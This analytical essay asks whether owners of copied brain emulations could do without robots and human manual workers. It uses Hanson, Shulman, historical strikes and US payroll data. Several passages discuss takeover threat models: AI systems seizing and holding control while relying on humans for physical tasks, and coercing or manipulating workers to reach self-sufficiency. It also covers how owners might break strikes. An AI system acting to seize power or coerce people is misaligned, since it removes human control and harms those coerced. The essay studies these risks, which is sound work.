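# Whether emulated expert workforces would still depend on robots and human manual labor

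## Copied minds as a workforce, and the physical work left over

A whole brain emulation is software that models one person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one, but writers on the future of technology have been working out the economics for more than thirty years, because emulations could be copied like any other program. Whoever held the file could run as many copies as the available computers allowed. Copies of one good engineer could staff a department, or even an industry. The owner of such a workforce might have little further need for other people's skills.

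Software cannot dig copper ore or replace a burnt-out transformer. The computers that run the copies need buildings and grid power, and they wear out. They depend on mines, factories, power plants, networks and transport (the *supply base*), which employ manual workers. Whether an emulated workforce would let its owner do without these workers, as well as those at desks, depends far more on robots than on brain emulation.

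### What an emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing the causal workings inside the brain, at a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model would pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would recall the event or report that it could not.

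An employer would care about that difference. Much of what a senior technician knows is tacit knowledge, which she uses every day but has never written down. A program trained on her reports and emails would miss most of it, but an emulation of her would have it even if no one could explain it.

The economist Robin Hanson (1994) explained in *If Uploads Come First* that people could copy a mind without understanding how it thinks. Researchers would learn how each small unit of the brain (a synapse, a cell, or a cluster of cells) changes state in response to its neighbors. They would then take one brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works, provided she knows the language it is written in. He called the result an "upload",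 and in *The Age of Em* (2016) he called the same thing an "em", short for "emulation".

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a complete human emulation is probably a few decades off. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show its synapses is about one cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it.

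### Copying, speed and saved states

A running emulation is a mental state held in hardware that keeps calculating the next state. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes copying an emulation by reading its state out as bits, sending them to other hardware and converting them back. The two minds are identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differ. The bits can also be stored, and a copy started from them years later continues from the moment of saving, with every skill it had then.

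This changes the price of expertise. Anyone who wants a thousand contract lawyers today has to pay, one way or another, for the training of a thousand people. Hanson gave a rough formula for the alternative in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. Once copies compete for a type of job, its wage falls to about

w = h + T/n + c

where h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one brain, T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, n is the number of copies of the trained emulation, and c is whatever extra it takes to get a second productive emulation to compete. Suppose the training costs as much as ten years of hardware. Divided among a million copies, it adds about five minutes' worth of hardware to the cost of each.

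Hardware that runs a mind twice as fast costs about twice as much, and Hanson expects this proportion to hold from at least a million times slower than a human brain to a million times faster. An hour of thought therefore costs roughly the same at any speed in that range. For about the same price, the owner can run a thousand engineers for a day or one engineer a thousand times faster, who does more than two and a half years of work in that day.

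Saved states could also reduce the hardware needed, though in an uncomfortable way. A copy that works eight hours and then ends uses a third as much hardware time as an emulation that works eight hours and rests for sixteen, which is why Hanson told io9 that most emulated workers would be short-lived. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, went further, proposing that the owner save an emulation's state at regular intervals, find the moment at which it worked best, and start every short task with a fresh copy from that moment. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take under an hour. For a longer job, the emulation would first learn whatever the job required, and copies from a new saved state would then do the work in pieces.

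### The argument in four premises

Together, these properties give an *emulated expert workforce*, in which many running copies of one or a few skilled people take the place of employees. Arguments about what its owners could manage without can draw mostly on Hanson and Shulman.

1. Emulations can do any skilled mental work.
2. Copies are cheap and numerous.
3. Owners can keep the copies loyal.
4. Machines that the copies control can do the physical work.

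Therefore a small group that owns the computers needs no one else's labor.

There are real doubts about the first three premises. On premise 1, Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation must include. Candidates are hormones, glial cells and the chemical signals that modulate whole circuits. Hanson adds that people in most jobs learn mainly by watching and working with colleagues, so even a very fast mind could not learn a trade from books alone. Only the first copy would have to learn this way. Premise 2 depends on hardware that does not yet exist at the right price. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that even a simplified model of a mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory. That is several times what the largest single graphics processor holds.

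Premise 3 is the easiest to doubt. Shulman's answer is that the owner can test for loyalty and then preserve it. Before copying a saved state widely, the owner gives copies of it exhaustive psychological tests and staged temptations, and watches the software directly while they respond. Every later copy starts with the motives that passed. Each works for a limited time before a fresh copy replaces it, so that its values don't have time to drift. The scheme requires copies who consent to their own deletion. The reviewer in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* could not believe that they would go along so quietly, since each would be a fully aware person with its own identity. Hanson himself thought that some families of copies would be very loyal and others might fight constantly.

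Any of these doubts could defeat the argument, regardless of what robots can do. The analysis below assumes premises 1 to 3 are true and tests premise 4.

That premise also covers making and maintaining the machine bodies themselves. A *machine body* is any robot, vehicle or arm through which an emulation or an AI acts on the physical world. Somebody has to mine the metal for these bodies, build them, deliver them and replace their worn bearings. If people do that work, the group still needs people, however good the robots are at everything else. The conclusion also contains the words "no one", which makes it much stronger than a claim that most jobs would disappear.

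Hanson's wage formula shows why the cheapness of copies does not carry over. For a physical job the formula needs another term, b, for the cost of a machine body:

w = h + b + T/n + c

Making more copies shrinks T/n almost to nothing but doesn't change b. A million copies of one electrician, all working at once, need a million bodies. Saved states help somewhat, because a rested copy can take over a body as soon as the previous copy tires, so the body never has to sit idle while a mind rests. Running the minds faster helps much less. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that the physical processes early uploads managed would run at a pace suited to ordinary humans, so a much faster mind might not be worth the cost of its hardware. In the io9 interview, he matched the speed of the mind to the machine, with slow emulations for supertankers and fast ones for tiny factories.

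### Physical jobs in Hanson and Shulman

In a 1994 essay, Hanson argues that the first uploads would need some link to the world just to stay sane, and that "very crude fingers and eyes or ears" would be enough for trades such as writing novels or doing mathematics. Better android bodies, or virtual reality, might eventually make uploads productive in most trades. Until then, lacking ordinary bodies could put them at a disadvantage against human workers and limit how many they displaced. He concludes in a footnote that janitors' jobs should be safe for longer than programmers'.

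Hanson also expected handling objects to remain a big part of useful work for a long time. He thought uploads would do much of it, because brains cope with the physical world so much better than the software people write. He mentioned minds that stay in one place and operate distant bodies over a fast connection, an arrangement now known as *teleoperation*. But he did not ask who would make the bodies. He wrote that the upload population could grow as fast as factories could turn out new brains and bodies, if someone could find the money to pay the factories, and he assumed that the factories would be available.

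In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, most emulations work in virtual offices. While writing the book, Hanson told io9 that most would do desk jobs such as engineering or finance, and that some would do physical jobs "like assembling or cleaning" in robotic bodies with shapes and sizes to suit the task. *Reason* magazine describes the same division, with android bodies for emulations that deal with the physical world. Hanson also lists physical versus virtual work among the divisions in emulated society, alongside rich versus poor and young versus old, so he evidently expected physical workers to be numerous enough to form a class.

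Human manual workers have almost no place in the world Hanson describes. Hanson writes that humans there cannot earn wages and live like retirees, on what they own. The cities are dense stacks of computer hardware. Cooling pipes take up roughly half their volume, and the water leaves those pipes close to boiling. Conditions inside may be toxic to humans, and Hanson infers that cities would keep them out of most places for their own safety. Workers with machine bodies do the repairs there, such as mending leaking pipes.

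Premise 4 is already true in the world of *The Age of Em*. Hanson openly assumes that emulations are cheap, then applies standard theory to a world that contains them, some way past the transition. That is a reasonable way to write the book, but it makes the book weak evidence on whether robots could take over the supply base, or how long the owners of the first emulations would have to wait for them. The book also assumes that other artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, so the minds that guide its robots are mostly emulated people. That assumption predates today's AI systems.

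Shulman's paper makes the strongest claims about what a small group could do with copies and has the least about bodies. Shulman writes in the introduction that emulations could replace humans in "almost any cognitive task", and one paragraph later that they can perform "almost any task more cheaply". Nothing in between justifies dropping the word "cognitive". The abstract also includes the broader claim, that emulations substitute for human labor in almost every economic niche.

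The omission matters most in the passage on political power. Shulman imagines saved states "copied billions of times" to staff a military, a bureaucracy and a police force that all share one ideology, and there might be one copy to watch every other resident. The bureaucracy would need little beyond computers, since officials read files and make decisions. Emulations could also do much of the watching on computers, if somebody has installed the cameras. But arresting people and occupying a town require physical bodies, and Shulman does not say what bodies the police and soldiers would use. Elsewhere he supposes a war in which one side loses ninety percent of its emulations and soon replaces them on new hardware, built with the spoils. He does not say who or what would build that hardware either.

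Shulman was writing about why copies of one mind might cooperate to the point of self-sacrifice, and he called his seven-page paper a very brief sketch. Nearly everything he says still holds if we assume good robots. But citing his billions of copies as if they could all do manual work ignores that assumption.

A gap in premise 4 would also weaken Hanson's 1994 scenario much less than it would weaken the four-premise argument. Hanson describes a market in which humans and uploads trade, and he recommends that they live and work together. If robots are slow to arrive in that scenario, janitors and electricians keep their paid jobs, and uploads buy the services they cannot perform themselves. A small group that intends to manage without everyone else would still depend on people for each job its machines cannot do, and those people might stop working.

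## What it means to depend on manual workers

If the owners of emulations need other people for physical work, those people might have great power over them, or might just be a minor expense. The word "dependence" covers both cases because it can mean needing workers' hands, their skill or their consent. Emulation can supply a great deal of skill but no hands, and whether it lets an owner ignore the workers' wishes varies from job to job.

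### Hands, skill and consent

Depending on manual workers means needing a body in a particular place. If some material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about how long AI systems will have this need, between Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics. Lee's examples include climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. A machine might do 99 percent of such a job and still need a person on site for the rest.

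Factories need skilled workers, not just enough workers. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. Billions of people would be available to restart the factories, but he thinks doing so could take decades. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem, and much of this knowledge is tacit.

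An emulation of one of these technicians would keep her know-how available whether or not she came to work. This is the greatest advantage of owning emulations. But in Lee's example the know-how is spread across thousands of people, so copies of one or a few experts would have only a small part of it and would have to learn the rest. Cotra expects capable AI systems to learn such know-how by studying textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. Emulations could do the same, though thinking faster would not shorten the time it takes to process a batch of chips.

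Consent means the workers are willing to do the job and could refuse. Lee imagines a society in which an AI model makes all the high-level decisions, while people wearing cameras and earpieces do exactly what it tells them. The AI would then have all the skill it needed, but its position would depend entirely on whether those people cooperated. Lee doesn't think they would accept this, and hopes they wouldn't.

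### When needed workers hold power

Workers can be essential and still have no power. A data center needs cleaners, because dust eventually damages equipment, but if the cleaners walk out on Monday the owner can hire others by Friday. The computers will not have noticed. Needed workers have power over an owner when two things are true:

1. They can act together, and keep it up under pressure.
2. The time to replace them is longer than the time to failure.

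*Time to failure* (F) is how long the system keeps running after its human workers stop. *Time to replace* (R) is how long it takes to put other workers or machines in their place. R has two parts, the time to find new hands and the time to give them the skill:

R = R(hands) + R(skill)

Suppose that a data center can run for three weeks without its cooling technicians, and that the owner can recruit substitutes in one week but needs a year to train them. If the technicians strike, they can shut the data center down long before the substitutes are ready. If an emulated technician could talk each substitute through the work from the first day, R would fall from 53 weeks to little more than one, and the strike would fail. The figures are invented, but they show that emulation works by reducing R(skill). If no substitutes are willing and the replacements have to be robots, R(hands) includes the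 time to build the robots.

The requirement that workers act together is just as demanding. *Carbon democracy* (Mitchell 2009), a history of how energy supplies shaped politics, recounts that Friedrich Engels dismissed the general strike in 1873. He thought workers lacked the resources and organization for one, and that if they ever acquired them, they would already be strong enough to overthrow the state. Strikers can also hold out for only a limited time, because they have to eat.

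### From tens of millions of workers to none

Dependence also comes in degrees. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. The number of people needed changes what an owner would have to do to keep them all working.

- With a residual workforce of *millions*, the owner has a society to govern. Workers on that scale need housing, doctors and schools, and they live in many places.
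- *Thousands* of workers would fit on one company's payroll. The owner could screen each of them and pay them all extremely well.
- *Hundreds* could live on a few guarded sites, or the owner could recruit them entirely from people who shared the owner's aims.
- At *self-sufficiency* the number is zero.

Cotra thinks the political danger grows as an AI system needs fewer manual workers. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, coerced people or willing defectors might be enough to keep it running against everyone else's wishes. Lee doubts that the number can get that low before robots can do nearly everything, because the remaining tasks are scattered across the world.

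A smaller workforce is easier to buy off or imprison, but it isn't necessarily weaker. A few hundred technicians who know each other can organize far more easily than ten million strangers, and more production stops when they stop working. Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if humans must still do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to the twentieth. Binder concludes that a few tasks that resist automation would hardly limit growth. That may be right, but the economy would depend on its workers as much as before, because by the end of the boom the same number of people would be needed to produce twenty times as much output.

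*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, January 5, 2026) provides a definition for the bottom of the scale. Cotra wanted a milestone less vague than "artificial general intelligence". She defines a completely self-sufficient AI population as "a set of AI systems along with enabling physical infrastructure" that "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". The infrastructure includes chips, the industries that make and power them, and robots able to build and maintain those industries. "Indefinitely" means until growth reaches hard physical limits.

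This definition works equally well with emulations in place of the AI systems, but it requires more than some owners would want. An owner content with the copies already running needs only maintenance and replacement, while Cotra's test also requires growth and eventually new science to get around shortages of materials and power.

One of Cotra's two qualifications is that self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as capability. AI systems might be able to run power plants through robots while humans still do the work, because nobody has handed it over. If everyone then died, the systems might struggle to build and install the robots before the grid failed. In the terms used above, robots that work in a laboratory do not bring R below F until there are enough of them in the right places. Cotra doesn't expect a long gap between capability and deployment, since she thinks companies will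 race to automate as soon as they can.

Her other qualification is that AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control of it "while still depending on humans for key physical tasks". They might also reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing the people who build what they need. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd tasks, and no one is sure how replaceable those people are, though a strike could reveal it.

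### Coal miners and oil workers

Mitchell describes how, by the end of the nineteenth century, industrial countries relied on large numbers of workers at the junctions of the few railways and canals that carried huge quantities of energy from a few coalfields. Miners worked in pairs in underground chambers, chose where to cut and rarely saw a supervisor, which helped them organize. Between 1881 and 1905, coal miners in the United States struck about three times as often as the average worker in a major industry.

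Governments noticed this dependence. A wave of coal strikes in 1889 shocked the German Kaiser into dropping Bismarck's hard line on labor and backing reforms. In March 1890, 260,000 people stopped work in the mines of England and Wales, and the press reported that the large factories of the north were about to run out of coal. In 1918 Mackenzie King, a labor adviser to the Rockefellers and later prime minister of Canada, thought that stopping the mines and railways at a few days' or weeks' notice would paralyze a nation more effectively than a wartime blockade. King was worrying about a short F, and a few hundred thousand miners could not be replaced quickly.

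Mitchell argues that oil weakened this hold. Underground pressure pushes oil to the surface, so producing it takes fewer workers per unit of energy than coal, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replaced railway crews, and tankers eliminated the work of stokers and coal heavers. If workers struck at one site, a tanker could load oil at another, so the company didn't have to replace the strikers. According to Mitchell, American planners paid to convert Western Europe from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken its coal miners.

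When oil workers did strike, their employers often found ways to defeat them. In August 1936, during the Arab revolt in Palestine, strike organizers tried to stop the refinery, port and railway at Haifa. According to Mitchell, the strike failed because the British put naval engineers in charge of the trains and staffed the docks and refinery with Jewish workers. R was short because people with both the hands and the skill for the work were already nearby. In 1948, Iraqi oil workers closed the K3 pumping station, which supplied fuel to the other stations on the pipelines to the Mediterranean, and posted guards to keep any gasoline from leaving. The company surrounded the station with machine guns and armored cars and cut off the strikers' food. After two weeks the strikers gave up the station and marched on Baghdad, but the police trapped them on the way.

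The strike at K3 failed even though K3 was about as good a choke point as a strike committee could hope for. Labban, in *Book Review*, takes such defeats as evidence against Mitchell. Reviewing the 2011 book that grew out of Mitchell's article, he points out that troops, temporary workers and a rerouted pipeline beat the Middle Eastern strikers, and that none of these has much to do with the physical properties of oil. Governments later used the same wells and pipelines to cut supplies for political ends, so the network could plainly be disrupted. Labban also criticizes Mitchell for passing over the strikes by Mexican oil workers that led to nationalization in 1938. He argues that workers' power comes from political organization, including parties, newspapers and a shared sense of grievance, and that Mitchell attributes it to the fuel instead.

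Each is strong on one half of the condition. Mitchell explains why a coal strike took effect so quickly and why oil companies could wait out a strike or go elsewhere. Labban explains why workers at an equally good choke point might or might not keep control of it. An owner of emulations would have reason to study both, since the owner could redesign the supply base to have fewer choke points and keep the people at the remaining ones from organizing.

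### Berlin, March 1920

The general strike against the Kapp Putsch is probably the clearest case of workers bringing down a group that had seized a state. On March 13, 1920, right-wing irregular troops marched into Berlin, occupied the main government buildings and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. According to German History in Documents and Images, the army did nothing to stop them. The elected government fled the city, and the trade unions agreed to a general strike that shut down factories, transport, power and communications. Riddell (2021), in *1920*, puts the number of strikers at 12 million.

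By March 15, Berlin had no electricity, gas or running water, and on March 17 the plotters gave up. F was a matter of days, and the plotters could not have replaced 12 million strikers in that time. The strikers were also unusually well placed to act together, because every union agreed and a legitimate government supported them.

But Kapp needed clerks and bankers as well as people at the power station. German History in Documents and Images gives equal credit to the officials in the Berlin ministries, who stayed loyal to the elected government, and records that the central bank refused to pay out money to the plotters.

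An emulated workforce would have solved the first of these problems. Copies of one obliging official could have run the ministries, as in Shulman's bureaucracy of identical minds, and a copied banker could have released the money. It is hard to tell how long Kapp would then have lasted, because both kinds of refusal happened in the same four days. But the strike at the power stations would have hurt him more than it did, because emulated clerks, unlike human ones, cannot work without electricity.

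### The Iranian oil strikes of 1978

A state can depend on a small share of its workers, as Iran did on its oil workers. Jafari's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil* puts the oil industry's share of Iran's 3.54 million workers at 2.3 percent, or about 80,000 people. Including subcontractors raises it to 4.5 percent, or about 160,000. These workers produced five to six million barrels a day, and the state relied on the revenue.

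Mass demonstrations against the shah had been going on since January 1978 without dislodging him, and in late September American military intelligence still expected him to stay in power for another ten years. By then, workers at the first refineries and oilfields had gone on strike. They went back after officials made concessions, then struck again in October and used the time to organize. At Ahwaz, the office staff elected a committee of 60 by signing their names next to their preferred candidates on a list on a wall. Workers at different sites could talk over the industry's internal telephone network, and many of the older ones knew each other from training schools or refinery overhauls.

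In December the oil workers struck again, this time demanding that the shah leave. In two oilfield towns the authorities forced people to work at bayonet point, but they walked out within about two weeks. When officials threatened to dismiss strikers, over 6,000 workers resigned. The threat would have worked if the government had had other people to run the wells. By early January the country's winter demand for fuel was almost four times what it was producing, and even the army was short of fuel. The shah left that month, and the monarchy fell in February.

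The strikers had the power to bring down the ruler, but Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the religious opposition, used that power to replace him. The strikers had committees at every site but no national organization. On December 29, Khomeini set up a committee to visit the oilfields and persuade enough workers to return to supply the home market. By late January, the committee was overseeing nearly the whole industry and issuing permits for exports. Jafari (2018), in *Fluid History*, argues that taking control of the strikes allowed Khomeini to determine the outcome of the revolution.

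Iran is also an exception. Jafari (2018), in *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran*, compares its oil strikes with those in Baku, Mexico and Iraq and finds that none of the others had so decisive an effect. Even in Iran, the strikers had a mass movement around them. *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019) cites the Iranian strikes as evidence against Mitchell, since the properties of oil did not prevent a mass strike there, and concludes that any explanation has to combine material factors with ideology and organization. The comparison is mildly reassuring for an owner of emulations because most strikes at choke points fail, but the owner can't predict which ones will succeed.

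### Migrant workers in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies depend on manual workers but have largely avoided needing their consent. Saudi Arabia's oil workers tried to organize in the 1950s. As Mitchell recounts, a ten-day strike in 1953 brought a promise of reforms and martial law in the oilfields. In July 1956, workers held a general strike to demand a constitution, unions and political parties. Aramco, the American company that held the oil concession, had its security department identify the leaders to the Saudi authorities, who imprisoned or deported them.

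Today most manual workers in the smaller Gulf states are migrants, many from South Asia. They build the towers and maintain the power and water plants, without which cities in that climate would soon be uninhabitable. They can't vote, and governments ban or tightly restrict independent unions. A migrant's right to stay has traditionally depended on an employer's sponsorship, so anyone who leads a strike risks losing their job and home and being deported.

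If all of these workers stopped at once, F would be short and R would be long. The rulers stay secure by preventing this. They can remove organizers within days, and they can replace any single worker, or a whole building site, from a very large pool of people abroad for whom the wages are worth the journey. Each worker consents to the job in a narrow sense, by taking it. But although the rulers need millions of workers, they don't need their approval of how they rule or have to offer them a share in government, and they have left them almost no political power.

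Oil money makes this easier. Binder observes that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that rulers who live off oil wells can often ignore them. He worries that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". The Gulf example suggests that partial automation might be enough. An owner whose emulations earned enough could pay for manual labor in the same way, and Cotra's point about controlling the world while humans do key physical tasks would then seem much less strange.

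The comparison is limited because the Gulf system relies on a large supply of people abroad who need work, and on foreign governments that let them leave. A small group trying to rule everybody would have no outside population to recruit from and nowhere to deport people to. On the other hand, emulations that took over desk jobs would leave many people looking for manual ones, which would shorten R(hands) without any migration. Binder expects rising demand to counteract this for a time, as investors bid against each other for construction workers and more people crowd into factories. Workers would be in their strongest position during that boom, while the owners were still building the robots to replace them.

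### Buying abroad and stockpiling

An owner who cannot make chips or spare parts without human labor could buy them from another country. The owner would still depend on workers, but in a foreign country, and would also need the factory's management and the foreign government to agree.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the number of sellers. Oil companies could send a tanker elsewhere because many ports sold much the same oil. Advanced chips are at the other extreme, and Cotra describes the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as the bottleneck for the whole AI industry. When there is only one seller, a strike or an export ban can cut off the buyer's entire supply, and the buyer can't send in engineers to keep the machines running, as the British did in Haifa. The owner also has to pay for the goods. Emulations could earn the money by selling engineering or legal work, roughly the market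 Hanson described in 1994, but an owner who relies on trade still depends on other people.

Stockpiles work differently. They leave the dependence where it is and lengthen the time to failure. If S is the stock, d the amount used per day and p the amount still being produced, then

F = S / (d − p)

If five percent of an owner's processors fail each year, a stock of spares equal to a fifth of the total will last four years. If the owner doubles the number of processors in use without adding spares, the stock will last two years. Storing spares therefore suits an owner who wants to stay at the same size much better than one who wants to grow.

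An owner who still depends on workers can sometimes defeat a strike by stockpiling enough to outlast their savings. Vettese (2022), in *Forum on Carbon Democracy Part 4*, notes that changes in Britain's energy system had strengthened the government against the coal miners by the 1980s. The authorities stockpiled coal at the power stations before the miners' strike of 1984–85 and burned far more oil during it. The power stayed on throughout the year-long strike, and the miners went back without a settlement, even though Britain still needed them.

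A stock is useful only if someone can deliver it. In December 1978, an Iranian strikers' organization claimed that the depots held enough fuel for a year and accused the government of withholding it. With production at about a quarter of demand, a year's fuel should have lasted about sixteen months by the formula above, yet within a week people were queuing for fuel across the country. The claim may have been false, or the government may have been withholding the fuel. But the depots also depended on workers, and Jafari recounts that when those near Tehran went on strike in October, thousands of drivers rushed to the pumps as soon as the radio announced it. A warehouse of spare processors has the same weakness if people have to fetch and install them.

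A large stock of one thing doesn't help if another runs out first, because the whole system fails as soon as any essential part does. Electricity is hard to store in bulk for more than hours or days, so an owner with a four-year supply of processors but no one to repair the power lines can operate only until the next bad storm brings the lines down.

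## How many people keep the computers and their suppliers running

A running emulation needs electricity and cooling every second, a new processor every few years, and newly mined copper only when somebody builds another data center or repairs a power line. The workers closest to the computer are a fairly small group, and their absence would matter within days. The groups further back in the supply chain are much larger, but the data center could run longer without them.

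### From the server hall back to the mine

Technicians inside a data center replace failed parts and maintain the pumps, chillers, batteries and backup generators. Other crews run the power plants that supply its electricity, and others inspect and repair the power lines and keep them clear of trees.

The computers also depend on chip factories, because processors wear out and need replacing. The factories need a constant supply of very pure water, gases and acids, and tools from a few specialized firms. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and each machine contains parts from many other companies. Mines supply the raw materials for the chemicals and metal. Cotra briefly describes one such chain, in which somebody mines quartz, turns it into sheets of silicon and etches the sheets into chips. The online atlas Globaia divides the physical supply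 chain of AI into 109 critical stages across 15 countries, with 213 dependencies between them. At 32 of the stages, one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

Data centers also need people to build them. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists the trades required: electricians, pipefitters, heating and cooling technicians, welders and laborers. Industry leaders increasingly see a shortage of these workers as much of a limit on growth as chips or power. In April 2025, Google announced a $10 million grant to train electricians, and the main American electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 people into the trade.

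Truck drivers and ships' crews connect all these places. The workers also need food, medical care and schooling for their children, so farms, hospitals and schools belong to the supply base for as long as the workers do. Any headcount therefore depends on which of these jobs it includes. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy.

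### US employment in the main groups

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) publishes monthly payroll counts for the United States. Its summary combines utilities with shops and freight, so the utilities figure below is an estimate by Revelio Labs (2026), a private data company. The figure closest to data centers comes from a separate Bureau series on computing infrastructure and web hosting, which covers far more than the technicians in the server halls.

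| Group | US employees | Month (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting | 466,000 | May |
| Utilities (Revelio Labs) | 612,000 | October |
| Mining and logging | 605,000 | October, preliminary |
| Construction | 8,367,000 | October, preliminary |
| Manufacturing | 12,681,000 | October, preliminary |
| Trade, transportation and utilities combined | 28,818,000 | October, preliminary |
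| All payroll employees outside farming | 159,293,000 | October, preliminary |

The first five groups add up to 22.7 million people, or about one payroll employee in seven. This total includes many people who don't help sustain computers and misses many who do. Most American builders and factory workers make things that computers don't need, such as houses, food and furniture. The total also leaves out chip workers in Taiwan, miners in Chile, and American truck drivers and farm workers. Utilities and computing infrastructure, the groups most closely involved in running an emulation, together employ only about 1.1 million people, including billing staff, or 0.7 percent of all payroll employees.

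Mining also employs few people. A more detailed table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) implies that about 39,000 of the 605,000 are loggers, which leaves some 566,000 in mines, quarries and oil and gas fields.

So far, the physical workforce shows no sign of shrinking as AI improves. Between January 2025 and October 2026, construction gained about 103,000 jobs, manufacturing gained 8,000, and mining and logging lost 17,000. The information sector, which includes software publishers and the data-center companies, lost 143,000, or five percent of its jobs. The counts don't show why these changes happened.

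Jobs can also be divided by whether they require someone on site. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman 2020) used survey descriptions of each occupation to estimate how many Americans could keep working through the pandemic entirely from home. It found that 37 percent of jobs, which paid 46 percent of all wages, could be done this way. Emulations without bodies could take roughly the same jobs. Applying these estimates to the October payrolls leaves about 100 million American jobs that need someone on site.

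An owner of emulations would not need all 100 million people, since many of them are waiters, shop assistants and hairdressers. The method also classifies whole jobs rather than individual tasks, so a plant engineer who has to walk around the plant counts as an on-site worker even though an emulation could write all her reports.

### How long each part runs unattended

Microsoft has come closest to testing how long servers last with nobody there. In 2018 it sank a sealed steel cylinder containing 864 servers off the Orkney Islands in Scotland, and in 2020 it raised the cylinder. The company reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land. The cylinder held dry nitrogen instead of air, and nobody was inside to knock a cable loose. Computers built this way could probably run unattended for years.

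But the cylinder's electricity came through a cable from Orkney, where people kept the grid going. A data center on land usually has enough diesel to run for one to a few days if the grid fails, and then somebody has to deliver more.

Grids can fail much faster than servers. On August 14, 2003, a high-voltage line in northern Ohio sagged into an untrimmed tree and shut off. Two more lines failed the same way. The alarm software in the control room had stopped working, so the operators didn't realize what was happening. About an hour after the first line failed, the blackout spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. No country has tried running a grid without operators or tree crews, but it might last only hours on a hot afternoon, or weeks in mild weather.

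Chip factories are also fragile because they are slow to restart. Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, lost power during a winter storm in February 2021. The storm ended within days, but the factory did not return to normal until about the end of March, even though its workers were available throughout. A factory like this could lose far more production from a short strike than it would have made during the strike.

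Emulations already running would continue if a chip factory stopped, and the factory itself might keep producing if a mine that supplies it closed. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene closed the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, the main source of the very pure quartz in the crucibles where manufacturers melt silicon. The mines stayed closed for about two weeks, and chip production continued from stocks.

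The computers would fail soonest if the people who run the grid stopped working, and would keep running longest if only the miners and toolmakers stopped. Farmers are also far up the supply chain, but losing them would cause a failure sooner because power station crews need food.

### Tens of millions or thousands

Cotra estimates that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, but she says this is a guess. In the debate, she called for a detailed map of AI production, showing what people and machines do at each stage and how many humans "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs". The American payroll figures are compatible with her number. If a quarter of the 22.7 million people in the five groups worked on something that computers need, that would be nearly six million people in the United States alone, before counting Taiwan, China or the mines.

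On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that removing all the humans from any major sector would still reduce its output by 100 percent. A modern farm has far better machines than a medieval one, but it also produces nothing if nobody works on it. She names three later stages. A sector reaches *adequacy* when its machines can first produce something by themselves, however badly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people would, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output.

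Until machines reach adequacy, workers can stop production completely if they all strike, even if machines do nearly all the work. After that, a strike can only slow production, though perhaps by 95 percent. Cotra points out that nobody is likely to notice when AI research reaches adequacy, because no company would hand work over to systems that could barely manage it. Adequacy in mining and power-line work would probably go unnoticed for the same reason.

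Cotra and Lee disagree most about the stage just before that. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing the physical work while people do "stuff around the edges", as in factories where almost the only human job is picking things up and putting them down. She asked Lee whether only a few thousand of those millions of bodies might have to be human, and he said no.

Lee's main reason is that the tasks left over for people are so geographically scattered. He won't commit to a number of people, but thinks it might be millions, tens of millions or even hundreds of millions. His other reason is cost. He argues that for most factory work, a simple machine bolted to the floor can do 90 percent of the job if someone brings it a box of parts. Replacing that person requires a robot that can walk around, which costs more and breaks more often. Lee therefore expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent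 of a job, hire a person for the rest and expand that arrangement.

Lee said that if only a thousand bodies were necessary, the AI could use humanoid robots that broke down every week, and constantly repair or replace them. He thinks the robots must be cheap and durable because there are so many remaining jobs.

The cost argument applies better to an ordinary company than to an owner who wants to be free of other people. A company has no reason to pay $200,000 for a robot that saves it $50,000 in wages, but an owner who feared a strike might think it worth the price. The geographical argument applies to both, because paying more does not shorten the distance between the mine and the power station.

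### One person at every site

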